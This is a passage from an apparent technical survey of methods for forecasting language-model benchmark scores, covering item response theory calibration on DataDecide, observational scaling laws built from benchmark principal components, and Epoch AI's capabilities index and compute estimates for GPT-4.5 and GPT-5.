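Bhagia and colleagues tested forecasting at a larger scale than DataDecide offers. From 16 small models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, they predicted the scores of a 7-billion and a 13-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks. The small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones. The average error was 3.8 points of accuracy for the 7-billion model and 4.2 for the 13-billion one. Predictions for both models were within 2 points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA, but off by about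 17% of the true score on ARC Challenge. The researchers left out BoolQ and WinoGrande because the loss and accuracy on them were too noisy.

Truong and colleagues say that their method reduces the number of parameters for M models and N questions from the order of M × N to the order of M + N. That reduction is relative to fitting a separate curve for every model on every question, which the conventional method doesn't do. The conventional method fits seven parameters for each mixture on each benchmark, or 1,750 for 25 mixtures and ten benchmarks. The item response method needs a difficulty and a discrimination for each of 37,682 questions, or 75,364 parameters, before it fits any mixture. After that, each additional mixture needs two parameters per benchmark instead of seven. It needs two for each benchmark, rather than two in total, because Truong and colleagues estimated a separate ability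 on each benchmark and left a shared ability to future work.

### The procedure and the measure of success

The experiment had five steps:

1. Choose 5 of the 25 mixtures at random and calibrate the items on the answers of their checkpoints.
2. For each of the other 20 mixtures, estimate the ability of every checkpoint from 50 adaptively chosen questions per benchmark.
3. Fit the line θ = α + β·log10 C to the final checkpoints of the smaller models in each mixture.
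4. Extend the line to the 1-billion size and average the item curves at that ability.
5. Rank the 20 mixtures by the forecasts and compare the ranking with the true accuracies at 1 billion parameters.

They repeated steps 3 to 5 with larger and larger models in the fit to see how much compute a good ranking takes. They averaged the results over five random choices of calibration mixtures.

The measure of success, decision accuracy, comes from DataDecide. It is the share of all pairs of mixtures for which the forecast correctly picks the more accurate mixture. With 20 mixtures there are 190 pairs, and guessing gets half of them right on average. Suppose three mixtures have true accuracies of 50%, 48% and 45%, and the forecasts are 70%, 66% and 67%. The forecasts order every pair correctly except the second and third, so decision accuracy is two out of three, or 67%.

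Every forecast in that example is about 20 points too high, but this doesn't affect decision accuracy. That measure is the right test for a developer choosing between data mixtures, but it is only indirect evidence of how well the method predicts a future model's score. Truong and colleagues don't report the forecast errors for the 1-billion models in points of accuracy.

The true ranking is also uncertain. Magnusson and colleagues found that the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model can vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. With that much variation, if two mixtures truly differ by 1 point, single runs put them in the wrong order 36% of the time, and averages of three runs do so 27% of the time. A method can therefore score 100% on pairs this close only by luck.

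### How many questions the method saves

The method reduced the number of questions by 98.7%, from 37,682 to 500 across ten benchmarks. Truong and colleagues report 99.9% because they compare the 50 questions used for one benchmark with the total for all ten. Both figures leave out calibration, in which the checkpoints of five mixtures answered every question. Counting those answers, the experiment used about 21% of the full matrix. That share would fall if later studies reused the same item parameters.

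Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026), an article from the researchers' university, reports that the method cut computational demands by as much as 99% and could save millions of dollars in training costs. The experiment does not support the claim about training costs, because the method reduces the number of questions put to the small models but the developer still has to train them.

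### Results by benchmark

Truong and colleagues compared six methods. Two were conventional, fitted to accuracy or to the average probability of the correct answer. The other four were item response methods with one or two parameters per item, fitted to marks or to probabilities (Beta-IRT).

| Benchmarks | Result for Beta-IRT |
|---|---|
| ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, MMLU | Level with the conventional route on probabilities; both beat the other methods |
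| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | Better than all other methods |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | No predictive trend |

On the first three benchmarks, the advantage comes from using probabilities, because the conventional route gains just as much from them. The next four are better evidence for the item response method, since it beat a rival that used the same probabilities, but the item curves may not be the reason. The benchmark loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, per byte, so the conventional route uses four of its seven fitted parameters to convert one form of a quantity into another. Its first step also fits three parameters, while the item response method fits two, and with only a few small models a three-parameter curve extrapolates less steadily than a straight line. A fairer rival, which Truong and colleagues did not try, would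 be a straight line fitted to the log-odds of each benchmark's average probability against log compute.

They also left out the simplest alternative, which is to train one small model on each mixture and assume that the ranking will hold at the larger size. Magnusson and colleagues found that this ranks about 80% of pairs correctly with models of around 150 million parameters, which take about 2% of the target model's compute. None of the eight versions of the conventional approach that they tried did better for the same compute. Ranking at one size fails when one mixture overtakes another as models grow. A method that fits slopes could in principle predict such crossings, but it is unknown whether the item response method does so often enough to beat the simple ranking.

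Beta-IRT also forecasts average probabilities, while the true ranking is by accuracy. Each probability is that of the correct answer's text, adjusted for length, so it is roughly an average per character. If that average is 0.6 for a 40-character answer, the model has about a one in a billion chance of producing the whole answer, but it still answers correctly if the wrong options score lower. An item's difficulty in Beta-IRT is therefore the ability at which the adjusted probability reaches 0.5, rather than the ability that gives an even chance of a correct answer.

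Such probabilities can still be informative. Magnusson and colleagues found that, on most tasks, the probability small models give the correct answer predicts the ranking of mixtures at 1 billion parameters at least as well as their accuracy does. But the total probability of all the answer options does about as well. They suggest this total may indicate how much text from the task's subject area a model has seen. When the small models' compute is within a factor of ten of the target's, accuracy tends to become the better predictor, and the probabilities sometimes become worse predictors. On a benchmark of this kind, a perfect forecast of probabilities would still rank some mixtures wrongly.

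### Why three benchmarks failed

Truong and colleagues apply their explanation for BoolQ to all three failures. They attribute them to the similarity of the questions, which they call homogeneity. On HellaSwag, the standard deviations of difficulty and discrimination were 0.29 and 0.30, between the very low values on BoolQ and the much higher ones on ARC Challenge. In their heatmap of the response matrix, with checkpoints and questions in order, ARC Challenge showed a smooth gradient, while BoolQ and HellaSwag showed almost none. They published standard deviations for only these three benchmarks, so the explanation is untested on WinoGrande and on the four benchmarks where the method did best.

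Homogeneity explains why the item response method has no advantage on a benchmark, but not why it would do worse than a plain average. If all questions had identical curves, ability would rise with the average score, and both would rank the mixtures in almost the same order. A plain average does work on HellaSwag, where Magnusson and colleagues could predict the order of more than 80% of pairs from answer probabilities with 0.01% of the target's compute, about what a 10-million-parameter model needs. A likely reason for the difference is that Truong and colleagues used only 50 questions, while DataDecide used the complete benchmark. When mixtures score close together, 50 questions may be too few to separate them, especially if each question has low discrimination. Truong and colleagues could check this by repeating the experiment on HellaSwag with every question.

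They also write that their results agree with a follow-up study of the same training runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) define two properties of a benchmark. Signal is the gap between the best and worst of a group of similar-sized models, divided by their average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average.

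Suppose models score between 40% and 50% on one benchmark, with an average of 45%, and a single model's score varies by 0.9 points. Dividing the 10-point range and the 0.9-point variation by the average gives a signal of 0.22 and noise of 0.02, a ratio of 11. On a second benchmark, scores lie between 30% and 32%, and a single model's score varies by 0.31 points. Noise is only 0.01, but signal is 0.065, so the ratio is 6.5 and the second benchmark is the worse guide to which model is better.

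Across the benchmarks in DataDecide, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor. The correlation is probably a little high, because Heineman and colleagues compared about 20 measures of spread and kept the one with the strongest correlation. If it was calculated from ten benchmarks, its 95% interval is also wide, from about 0.3 to 0.95.

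Heineman and colleagues agree only partly with Truong and colleagues. Truong and colleagues call HellaSwag extremely noisy, but Heineman and colleagues use it as their example of a benchmark with little noise and little signal. Their example of high noise combined with high signal is ARC Challenge, where the item response method does well. The two studies agree best on BoolQ, which has only two answer options and a low signal-to-noise ratio.

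Noise also matters when forecasting scores instead of rankings. Heineman and colleagues applied the conventional method to small models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks. The errors were larger on tasks where that model's score varied more between its last checkpoints (a correlation of 0.65). A forecast's error can be smaller than this variation only by chance.

### The straight line

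DataDecide is the main evidence that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Truong and colleagues plot the line for one mixture on all ten benchmarks and report that it looks the same for the other mixtures, for versions fitted to marks, and for versions with one parameter per item. The models span nearly five orders of magnitude in compute, which is wide for a trend of this kind, but Llama 2 70B used 1,200 times as much compute as the top of that range.

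The conventional route implies that the line must eventually bend. If some loss remains however much compute a developer uses, the probability of the correct answers has an upper limit, and so does ability calculated from those probabilities. A straight line would eventually pass that limit. Over a short range, a straight line and a bending one can look alike, so the success of one in DataDecide does not refute the other.

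Every model in the suite was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the suite also cannot be used to test what happens when compute and model size vary independently. Bhagia and colleagues trained each of their small model sizes on between 20 and 200 tokens per parameter. When they predicted loss from compute alone instead of from size and tokens, the curve fitted the small models worse on all eight tasks. It nevertheless predicted the larger models slightly better on average, with errors in loss of 4.4% instead of 5.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5.9% instead of 6.6% for the 13-billion-parameter one. On individual benchmarks, its predictions for these larger models were much better for ARC but worse for MMLU and HellaSwag.

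An earlier manuscript by Truong and colleagues, which used different models and data, gives less favorable evidence. They estimated the ability of checkpoints from the training of 13 models, using question difficulties that a previous study by Truong and others had calibrated on 42 to 91 leaderboard models. Ability estimated from 100 adaptively chosen questions was steadier than accuracy on 100 random ones. But in the plots of two models on two datasets, both ability and accuracy jumped rather than climbing smoothly with compute. These abilities were estimated from marks and from unfinished training runs, either of which could explain the contrast with DataDecide.

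### From easy questions to hard ones

If ability is a property of the model and not of the questions, an estimate from easy questions should predict performance on hard ones. Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into an easy and a hard part by the average probability of the correct answer across all checkpoints. They estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easy part alone, then combined it with the hard part's item parameters to predict the scaling curve on the hard part. The predicted curves were close to the true ones on OpenBookQA, their main example, and the average errors were generally small on the other benchmarks. Ability estimated from ARC Easy also predicted the curve on ARC Challenge.

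This helps a developer who wants to test a new model on fewer questions. It doesn't predict performance on questions that no model has answered, because the parameters of the hard questions were estimated from the calibration mixtures' answers to them.

Truong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the abilities estimated from the two ARC benchmarks, as evidence that both measure the same ability. Most other pairs of benchmarks also correlated strongly, with BoolQ the exception. But the models differ greatly in size, so Kearns's objection applies, and compute alone could produce these correlations. Suppose ability on each benchmark rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in compute, and each mixture adds its own effect with a standard deviation of 0.15, unrelated from one benchmark to the other. Over the 14 sizes in DataDecide, the two abilities would still correlate at 0.99, although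 a mixture that helped on one benchmark would be no more likely to help on the other. The correlation across the 25 mixtures at a single size would be the useful one for choosing data.

In their repeated-sampling experiment, Truong and colleagues also forecast how often a model solves a question at least once in many attempts. They calibrated the questions on eight of the 12 models and predicted the success rates of the other four from 50 attempts per question. They repeated this for 100 random splits of the models, and their predictions had smaller errors than the conventional estimate in nearly all cases. They call this evidence preliminary because it rests on so few models, most of them from the Qwen family or distilled into it.

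### Target-sized models in the calibration set

The experiment is a weaker test of extrapolation than it appears. Truong and colleagues describe the calibration set as five of the 25 mixtures, chosen at random, and each mixture contains models of all 14 sizes. They mention no step that removes the 1-billion-parameter checkpoints. The item parameters were therefore almost certainly fitted to answers from models as large as those whose scores the method forecasts. The method had to extrapolate only the ability line of each new mixture.

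This setting is realistic for a developer who has already trained several models at the target size and wants to know whether a new data mixture would be better, but not for someone forecasting the largest model yet. In the worked forecast, the main risk came from items that no existing model solves, and six marks from a model near the target's ability were as informative as hundreds from weaker ones. The DataDecide calibration set included models near the target's ability, so the experiment cannot show how large the error would be without them.

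A stricter test would need no new training. A researcher could calibrate on the five mixtures using only models below, say, 150 million parameters, then forecast the scores of the 1-billion-parameter models trained on the other 20. The drop in decision accuracy and the forecast error in points would show how much the method relies on calibration data from the target scale.

Magnusson and colleagues' small models solve almost none of the problems in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming tasks, so their accuracy is of little use for deciding which data mixture is better. Using the probability of the correct answer instead raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%. The same change made almost no difference on two mathematics benchmarks. Probabilities can sometimes make up for a lack of successful answers, but a forecaster can't count on it.

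Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs item difficulties calibrated in advance from other models' answers, which limits it to established benchmarks, while the conventional method can extrapolate to amounts of compute that nobody has used. They add that difficulties calibrated under one way of running a test may not hold under another, such as a different prompt format. They also concede that calibration may not be worth the effort when a benchmark already gives smooth probabilities and a developer only wants its average score.

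## Observational scaling laws, which use benchmark scores in place of compute

Truong and colleagues used DataDecide, which has 14 model sizes for every training recipe. Public model families usually have only three to five, which is too few to fit a curve and then test it. Pooling the families would give more models, but their compute is not comparable. Microsoft's Phi-2 and EleutherAI's Pythia 12B took almost the same compute to train (2.3 and 2.2 × 10²² FLOP), yet Phi-2 scored 57.9% on MMLU and Pythia 12B scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give.

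Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided both problems by using each model's scores on standard benchmarks instead of its compute. They call the result an observational scaling law because it uses only models that other people have already trained.

### From scores to components

They collected 77 base models, meaning models that developers had not yet tuned into assistants, from 21 families. For each model they gathered scores on eight benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), HumanEval (programming) and XWinograd (pronoun puzzles in several languages). The procedure then has two steps:

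1. Reduce the eight scores to three principal components. Model i's value on component k is θ_ik = Σ_b w_kb(s_ib − m_b), where s_ib is its score on benchmark b, m_b is the average score on that benchmark, and w_kb is a weight.
2. Fit a curve from the components to accuracy on a new task j: s_ij = c_j + (1 − c_j)·σ(d_j1 θ_i1 + d_j2 θ_i2 + d_j3 θ_i3 + h_j).

The fit minimizes squared error and keeps the floor c_j between 0 and 0.2. The fitted floor was usually 0. The table gives the weights. Ruan and colleagues named the components after the benchmarks that dominate them.

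| Benchmark | General component | Reasoning component | Programming component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| HellaSwag | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| WinoGrande | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.27 |
| GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
| XWinograd | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

The general component explains nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and all three together explain about 97%. Kearns's objection that a dominant component may mostly reflect model size also applies here.

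### Components and compute within a family

Within each family, the components should rise or fall in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

θ_ik = α_fk + β_fk·log10 C_i

This is the ability line θ = α + β·log10 C with a separate slope and intercept for each family f and each component k. Ruan and colleagues checked it on 12 families, and for the general component the line explained between 94% and nearly 100% of the variance. This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because some of these families have only three or four models and a straight line has two fitted parameters.

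The slopes differ by more than a factor of four, from 0.13 per tenfold increase in compute for Meta's older OPT models to 0.52 for Llama 2 and 0.58 for CodeLlama. Some of the difference reflects better training recipes. But the families with shallow slopes are mostly weak models that score barely above chance on benchmarks such as MMLU, so the relation with compute may also be curved across the whole range.

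The family's line must flatten eventually, because the component is a weighted sum of percentages, which cannot exceed 100%. If Llama 2 70B's scores all rose to 100%, its general component would increase by at most 1.21, even if it had started from 0 on GSM8K. At 0.52 per tenfold increase in compute, the line would pass that limit by the time compute reached about 200 times that of Llama 2 70B.

The reasoning component varies less regularly with compute. As compute increases, it moves in one direction in OPT, Pythia and BLOOM, and in the opposite direction in Llama 2. It shows no linear trend in the Falcon family, whose models span an 1,800-fold range of compute. A likely explanation is that weak models first improve on HellaSwag, which has a large negative weight, while stronger ones improve mostly on mathematics and code. If so, a forecaster who extended the line from weak models would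 predict a change in the wrong direction for strong ones.

### Llama-2-equivalent compute

To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues convert each model's components into an amount of compute. Let X_i be the sum inside σ in the curve for a task. They fit X = b + w·log10 C to the three Llama 2 models, then solve for the compute at which that line reaches any other model's X:

log10 C_eq = (X_i − b)/w

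C_eq is the model's Llama-2-equivalent compute, the amount a Llama 2 model would need to match it on the task. For GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, w is 2.04 and b is −5.53, with compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. The predictors leave out GSM8K itself in this case. Putting the published scores of three models into the published formula gives these values:

| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Accuracy on the fitted curve | Llama-2-equivalent compute (FLOP) |
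|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 2.2 × 10²² | 6% | 2.1 × 10²² |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | 69% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 16% | 8.0 × 10²² |

Llama 2 7B's equivalent compute is close to its actual compute, as it should be. Phi-2, which was trained partly on synthetic text, has an equivalent compute more than 50 times its actual compute. But the conversion depends on the task, since each task weights the components differently. For two-digit multiplication, the same calculation gives Phi-2 about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Equivalent compute therefore describes a model's performance on one task, not how efficiently its family trains in general.

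### Forecasting stronger models from weaker ones

For most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), then predicted the scores of the 30 models trained with more. They calculated the component weights from the first 47 models only. The baseline was a single logistic curve in log compute, fitted to all model families together.

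Four of the tasks come from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests. They are unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Earlier researchers had called them emergent because models scored near chance up to some size and then improved sharply. On the two arithmetic tasks, many models below the usual limit already scored almost perfectly, so Ruan and colleagues cut the limit to a quarter and removed GSM8K from the predictors.

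They also forecast GSM8K scores for three ways of answering: directly, with chain-of-thought prompting (the model writes out its reasoning first), and with self-consistency (a majority vote over five chain-of-thought answers). The table converts their mean squared errors on the stronger models to typical errors in percentage points. The last two columns add 20 models released later.

| Task | Compute only | Components | Compute only, with later models | Components, with later models |
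|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11.4 | 5.1 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Persian questions | 9.7 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 5.7 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27.4 | 13.0 | 25.1 | 11.4 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33.2 | 11.0 | 34.6 | 9.9 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 6.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19.2 | 6.9 | 21.2 | 7.7 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 19.5 | 7.5 | 21.4 | 8.0 |

The components reduced the typical error by half or more on every task. But the baseline is weak because it uses one curve for all families, which assumes that they all use compute equally well. Ruan and colleagues set out to drop that assumption. They also fitted separate compute curves to two families, and each gave one good forecast and one bad one. The curve for Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models missed by 1.8 points on word unscrambling and 6.6 on Persian questions. They concluded that fitting a curve to a single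 family usually takes at least five models.

The results also explain why some tasks look emergent. In Llama-2-equivalent compute, three-digit subtraction has a steepness of 5.50, so accuracy goes from 10% to 90% over a 6-fold increase. Word unscrambling has a steepness of 2.00 and needs a nearly 160-fold increase for the same gain. If the tested models were ten times apart in compute, the subtraction curve would look like a sudden jump even though it is smooth.

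On GSM8K, the fitted curves show that chain of thought helps more as models grow. At the compute of Llama 2 7B, the fitted accuracy is 6% with direct answers and 17% with chain of thought. At the compute of the 70B model, it is 17% and 61%. Self-consistency adds less, about 4 points over a single chain of thought at the smaller size and about 12 at the larger.

### Forecasting GPT-4 as an agent

OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the training compute of GPT-4 or Claude 2, so a compute curve could not include them, but their benchmark scores were available. Ruan and colleagues took chat models' scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, which test models on multi-step tasks, and held out the top 10% of models on each (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard).

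The typical error was 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6.0 on AgentBoard. HumanEval had the largest weight in both forecasts, which the researchers take as a sign that programming ability drives agent performance. The other weights are less consistent. GSM8K's weight was 2.28 for AgentBoard and −0.42 for AgentBench, so individual weights don't reliably show which skills an agent needs.

One or two held-out models are very few to judge a forecast by. When the researchers held out 20% of the models on AgentBench instead of 10%, the error rose to 7.6 points and the forecasts were too low. The scores also came from different sources, because the researchers used results the companies reported for most benchmarks.

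### The preregistered check

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and committed to testing them on models released afterwards, so they could not have adjusted the formulas to fit those models. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, the most capable open model in the group.

Adding the new models raised the typical error on five of the seven tasks and lowered it on the two arithmetic tasks. The largest increase was on GSM8K with direct answers, from 2.7 to 5.1 points, and the researchers say that forecast was a bit off. Since these errors average the new models with the 30 original ones, the error on the new models alone must have been larger. The components still predicted much better than compute on every task.

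### Tasks it predicted badly

The appendices contain several cases where the method failed or did worse than the simple baseline.

On a BIG-Bench task that uses the International Phonetic Alphabet, predictions from the components were typically off by 31 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with the reference text. Predictions from compute alone were off by 65 points, but predictions from the number of parameters alone were off by 30. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the eight benchmarks do not cover the skills this task needs. The method has this limit in general, because components can only predict what the original benchmarks measure.

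Compute alone also had a lower error on three-digit subtraction under the usual limit (5 points against 18) and on BIG-Bench Hard with chain of thought (6 points against 10). The researchers point out that averaging over many tasks may smooth out the differences between model families on BIG-Bench Hard.

On Persian questions, the outcome depended on the cutoff between weak and strong models. Averaged over forecasts that held out between 5% and 60% of the models, the squared error with three components was about twice that with compute and more than six times that with the general component alone. Most weak models score near chance on this task, so their scores provide little information for fitting three weights.

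The number of components matters a great deal on some tasks. The typical error on three-digit subtraction was 60 points with one or two components, compared with 13 with three. The programming component had a weight of 39.6 in the curve, compared with 6.0 for the general one, although it explains much less of the variance in scores. Components that explain little of the variance in the original benchmarks can therefore determine the forecast for a new task. Adding a fourth component raised the chain-of-thought error from 7 points to 17. Ruan and colleagues chose three partly because that number forecast the held-out models best, so the errors on those models are somewhat optimistic. The later models are a fairer test because the number of components was already fixed.

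### Choosing a few models to test

Testing all 47 weaker models on every new task takes time, so Ruan and colleagues looked for smaller sets to test. For every combination of whole model families within a budget, they calculated how uncertain the fitted curve's predictions would be, averaged over all models, and chose the combination with the lowest average. The calculation needs only the models' components, not their answers on the new task.

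With 12 models, the typical error on GSM8K with chain of thought was 11 points, up from 7 with all 47. According to the paper, this preserves the overall accuracy, but the increase is sizeable. The selected models still did much better than models picked at random, which gave an error of 23 points with 12 models and 40 with 20, in a single random draw. An item response forecaster has the same problem when choosing calibration models.

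### What the method needs to know first

All of these forecasts use a model's scores on the standard benchmarks to predict its score on another task, so the model must already exist and have been tested. Even the preregistered check, whose formulas predated Llama 3.1 405B, took that model's component values from its own benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues clarified in July 2024 that their predictions rest on benchmark scores and not on training compute. They also state that the method suits questions about existing models and does not carry over directly to planning a new training run.

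The method is useful for estimating how a model would do on an expensive test, or whether a prompting technique will help stronger models. To forecast the score of an untrained model, a forecaster must first predict its components from compute, using the family's line, and then put them into the curve.

Chaining the steps adds the error of the family's line to the error of the curve. On word unscrambling, the general component has a weight of 6.74. If the line is off by 0.1 in that component, about a fifth of what Llama 2 gains from ten times more compute, the log-odds change by 0.67. If the model would score 50%, that is an error of 16 points, more than three times the typical error in the table. A new family has no line until its developers have trained models of several sizes.

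### Comparison with a multidimensional item response model

The curve for a new task has the same form as the compensatory multidimensional curve with a guessing floor, except that each item is a whole benchmark and s_ij is an accuracy instead of a probability on one question. Ruan and colleagues note the connection with item response theory themselves. The main differences are in how the two methods obtain abilities:

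| | Observational scaling law | Multidimensional item response model |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A whole benchmark | One question |
| Ability | A fixed weighted sum of observed scores | Estimated from the answers by maximum likelihood |
| Existing benchmarks | Scores change in a straight line with ability | Chance of success follows an S-curve |
| New task | Accuracy follows an S-curve | Chance of success follows an S-curve |

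Using a fixed sum makes the method simple and stable, because the forecaster can calculate a new model's abilities without any fitting. But it also makes the method inconsistent. For example, MMLU accuracy changes linearly with ability when MMLU is one of the eight original benchmarks, but along an S-curve when it is the target.

Benchmark scores level off near their ceiling, and the straight-line version needs extra components to describe this. Between Llama 2 7B and 70B, the general component rose by about 0.52, which alone would raise the HellaSwag score by 0.38 × 0.52, or 20 points. The score rose by only 10 points, from 77.7% to 87.3%, because the benchmark was nearing its ceiling. The reasoning component, which changed by 0.15 and has a weight of −0.62 on HellaSwag, lowers the predicted gain by about 9 points. This component may therefore be partly a correction for the leveling off.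 An item response model could describe the same scores with a single ability by giving HellaSwag a lower difficulty than GSM8K.

### What later studies found

The work covers models from 2023 and early 2024, when some of its benchmarks were already becoming less useful. Falcon 180B scored 88.9% on HellaSwag, which leaves little room to tell stronger models apart. A forecaster reusing the method now would need harder benchmarks and new weights.

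Kearns judges that observational laws predict better than ones based on compute or parameter count. Kearns's own hidden-subtask experiment supports this for parameter count.

*What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) extends the idea to models that take images as well as text, predicting their accuracy from the text benchmark scores of the language models inside them. Three components again explained more than 95% of the variance. On two families, Falcon3 and Llama 3.2, replacing model size with the components lowered the average error from 0.0383 to 0.0087, even though the size-based law was fitted separately to each family and the component law was fitted once to both. Across all 32 language models in the study, the average error was 1.3%. These errors mostly measure fit to models already in the data, so they are weaker evidence about forecasting than the 2024 tests.

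*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats ability as a hidden quantity that benchmark scores measure imperfectly, so it is closer to an item response model for whole benchmarks. It criticizes earlier work on predicting benchmark scores for ignoring differences between model families and correlations between benchmarks.

A more serious doubt is whether the scores reflect general ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites a finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that training models on the tested tasks, or on similar ones, can make scores look more predictable than they are. If newer models have had more such training, all their benchmark scores rise together, and a component will predict one score from the others for reasons unrelated to general ability. The forecast would then fail on a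 new task that developers had not yet trained for, which is where a forecaster would most want to use it. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for test questions leaking into the training data.

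## When training compute no longer determines ability

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 is much more capable, but OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. The research organisation Epoch AI gives this estimate in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), though it describes the exact numbers as uncertain. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

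A forecaster who assumed 10²⁷ FLOP would have used the wrong compute figure. Even if they had somehow known the correct one, they would have predicted a model weaker than GPT-4.5. Measuring this second error requires both models' abilities on a scale that does not depend on compute.

### A common scale without compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale from published scores, with funding from Google DeepMind. They treat each benchmark as one item, without a guessing floor:

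s_mb = σ(d_b(θ_m − z_b))

Here s_mb is the accuracy of model m on benchmark b. Ho and colleagues fitted the parameters for 179 models and 38 benchmarks by least squares, with a small penalty on large values. Their 1,324 scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks link the others, so a 2023 model and a 2025 model can be placed on the same scale even if they share no benchmark. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1.

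In ten-fold cross-validation, which hides a tenth of the data at a time and predicts it from the rest, the fitted curves explained 86% of the variance in scores, with a typical error of about 10 points of accuracy. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explained 87%, so we can't tell from these data which shape is right. This test mostly measures how well the method predicts missing scores for models whose other scores are known. Forecasting the scores of stronger models is harder, and Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have scored well on them yet.

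Epoch updates the scale continuously as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. The index uses the same curve with a different fitting method. Epoch AI now assumes that scores follow a Beta distribution around the curve, as Truong and colleagues did for single questions, and gives each benchmark its own amount of noise. If σ_b is the noise of benchmark b at an expected score of 50%, the standard deviation at any expected score P is

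2σ_b·√(P(1 − P))

Noise of σ_b corresponds to a Beta-IRT precision φ of 1/(4σ_b²) − 1, so noise of 10 points gives φ = 24. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The fit does not use release dates or compute. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two.

| Model | Release | Ability (Ho and colleagues) | Index value, with 90% interval |
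|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 150 (fixed) |

The gain in ability from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 took two years and about ten times as much pre-training compute. The gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was slightly larger on both ability scales, and OpenAI achieved it in five months with a smaller training run. GPT-5's ability was measured at its highest reasoning setting.

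The error of a compute-only forecast can be estimated from how fast ability rises with compute. Within three generations of Meta's Llama models, Ho and colleagues found that ability rises by an average of 0.39 for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, raising ability from 2.09 to 2.65 with an unchanged recipe would take 28 times GPT-4.5's compute. The estimate ranges from 16 to 106 times depending on which Llama generation's slope is used.

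The compute line still held for GPT-4.5. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a line to Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and extended it from GPT-4 by a factor of ten in compute. GPT-4.5 landed on or above the line. So more pre-training still raised ability about as much as expected, but OpenAI had found other ways to raise it.

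Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. On Ho and colleagues' ability scale, o3 is 0.91 above GPT-4. At the Llama slope, a threefold increase in compute would account for 0.18 of that, or about a fifth. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, likewise attribute that year's gains on hard science and mathematics benchmarks largely to factors other than larger training runs.

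### Post-training and answer-time compute

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training. Since about September 2024, much of it has been reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the behavior that led to correct ones. Models trained this way, called reasoning models, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

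Before reasoning techniques, according to Epoch AI, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. With the new techniques, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and developers could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's example, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match an older model that used $200 million and $2 million. Epoch calls the factor of ten a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

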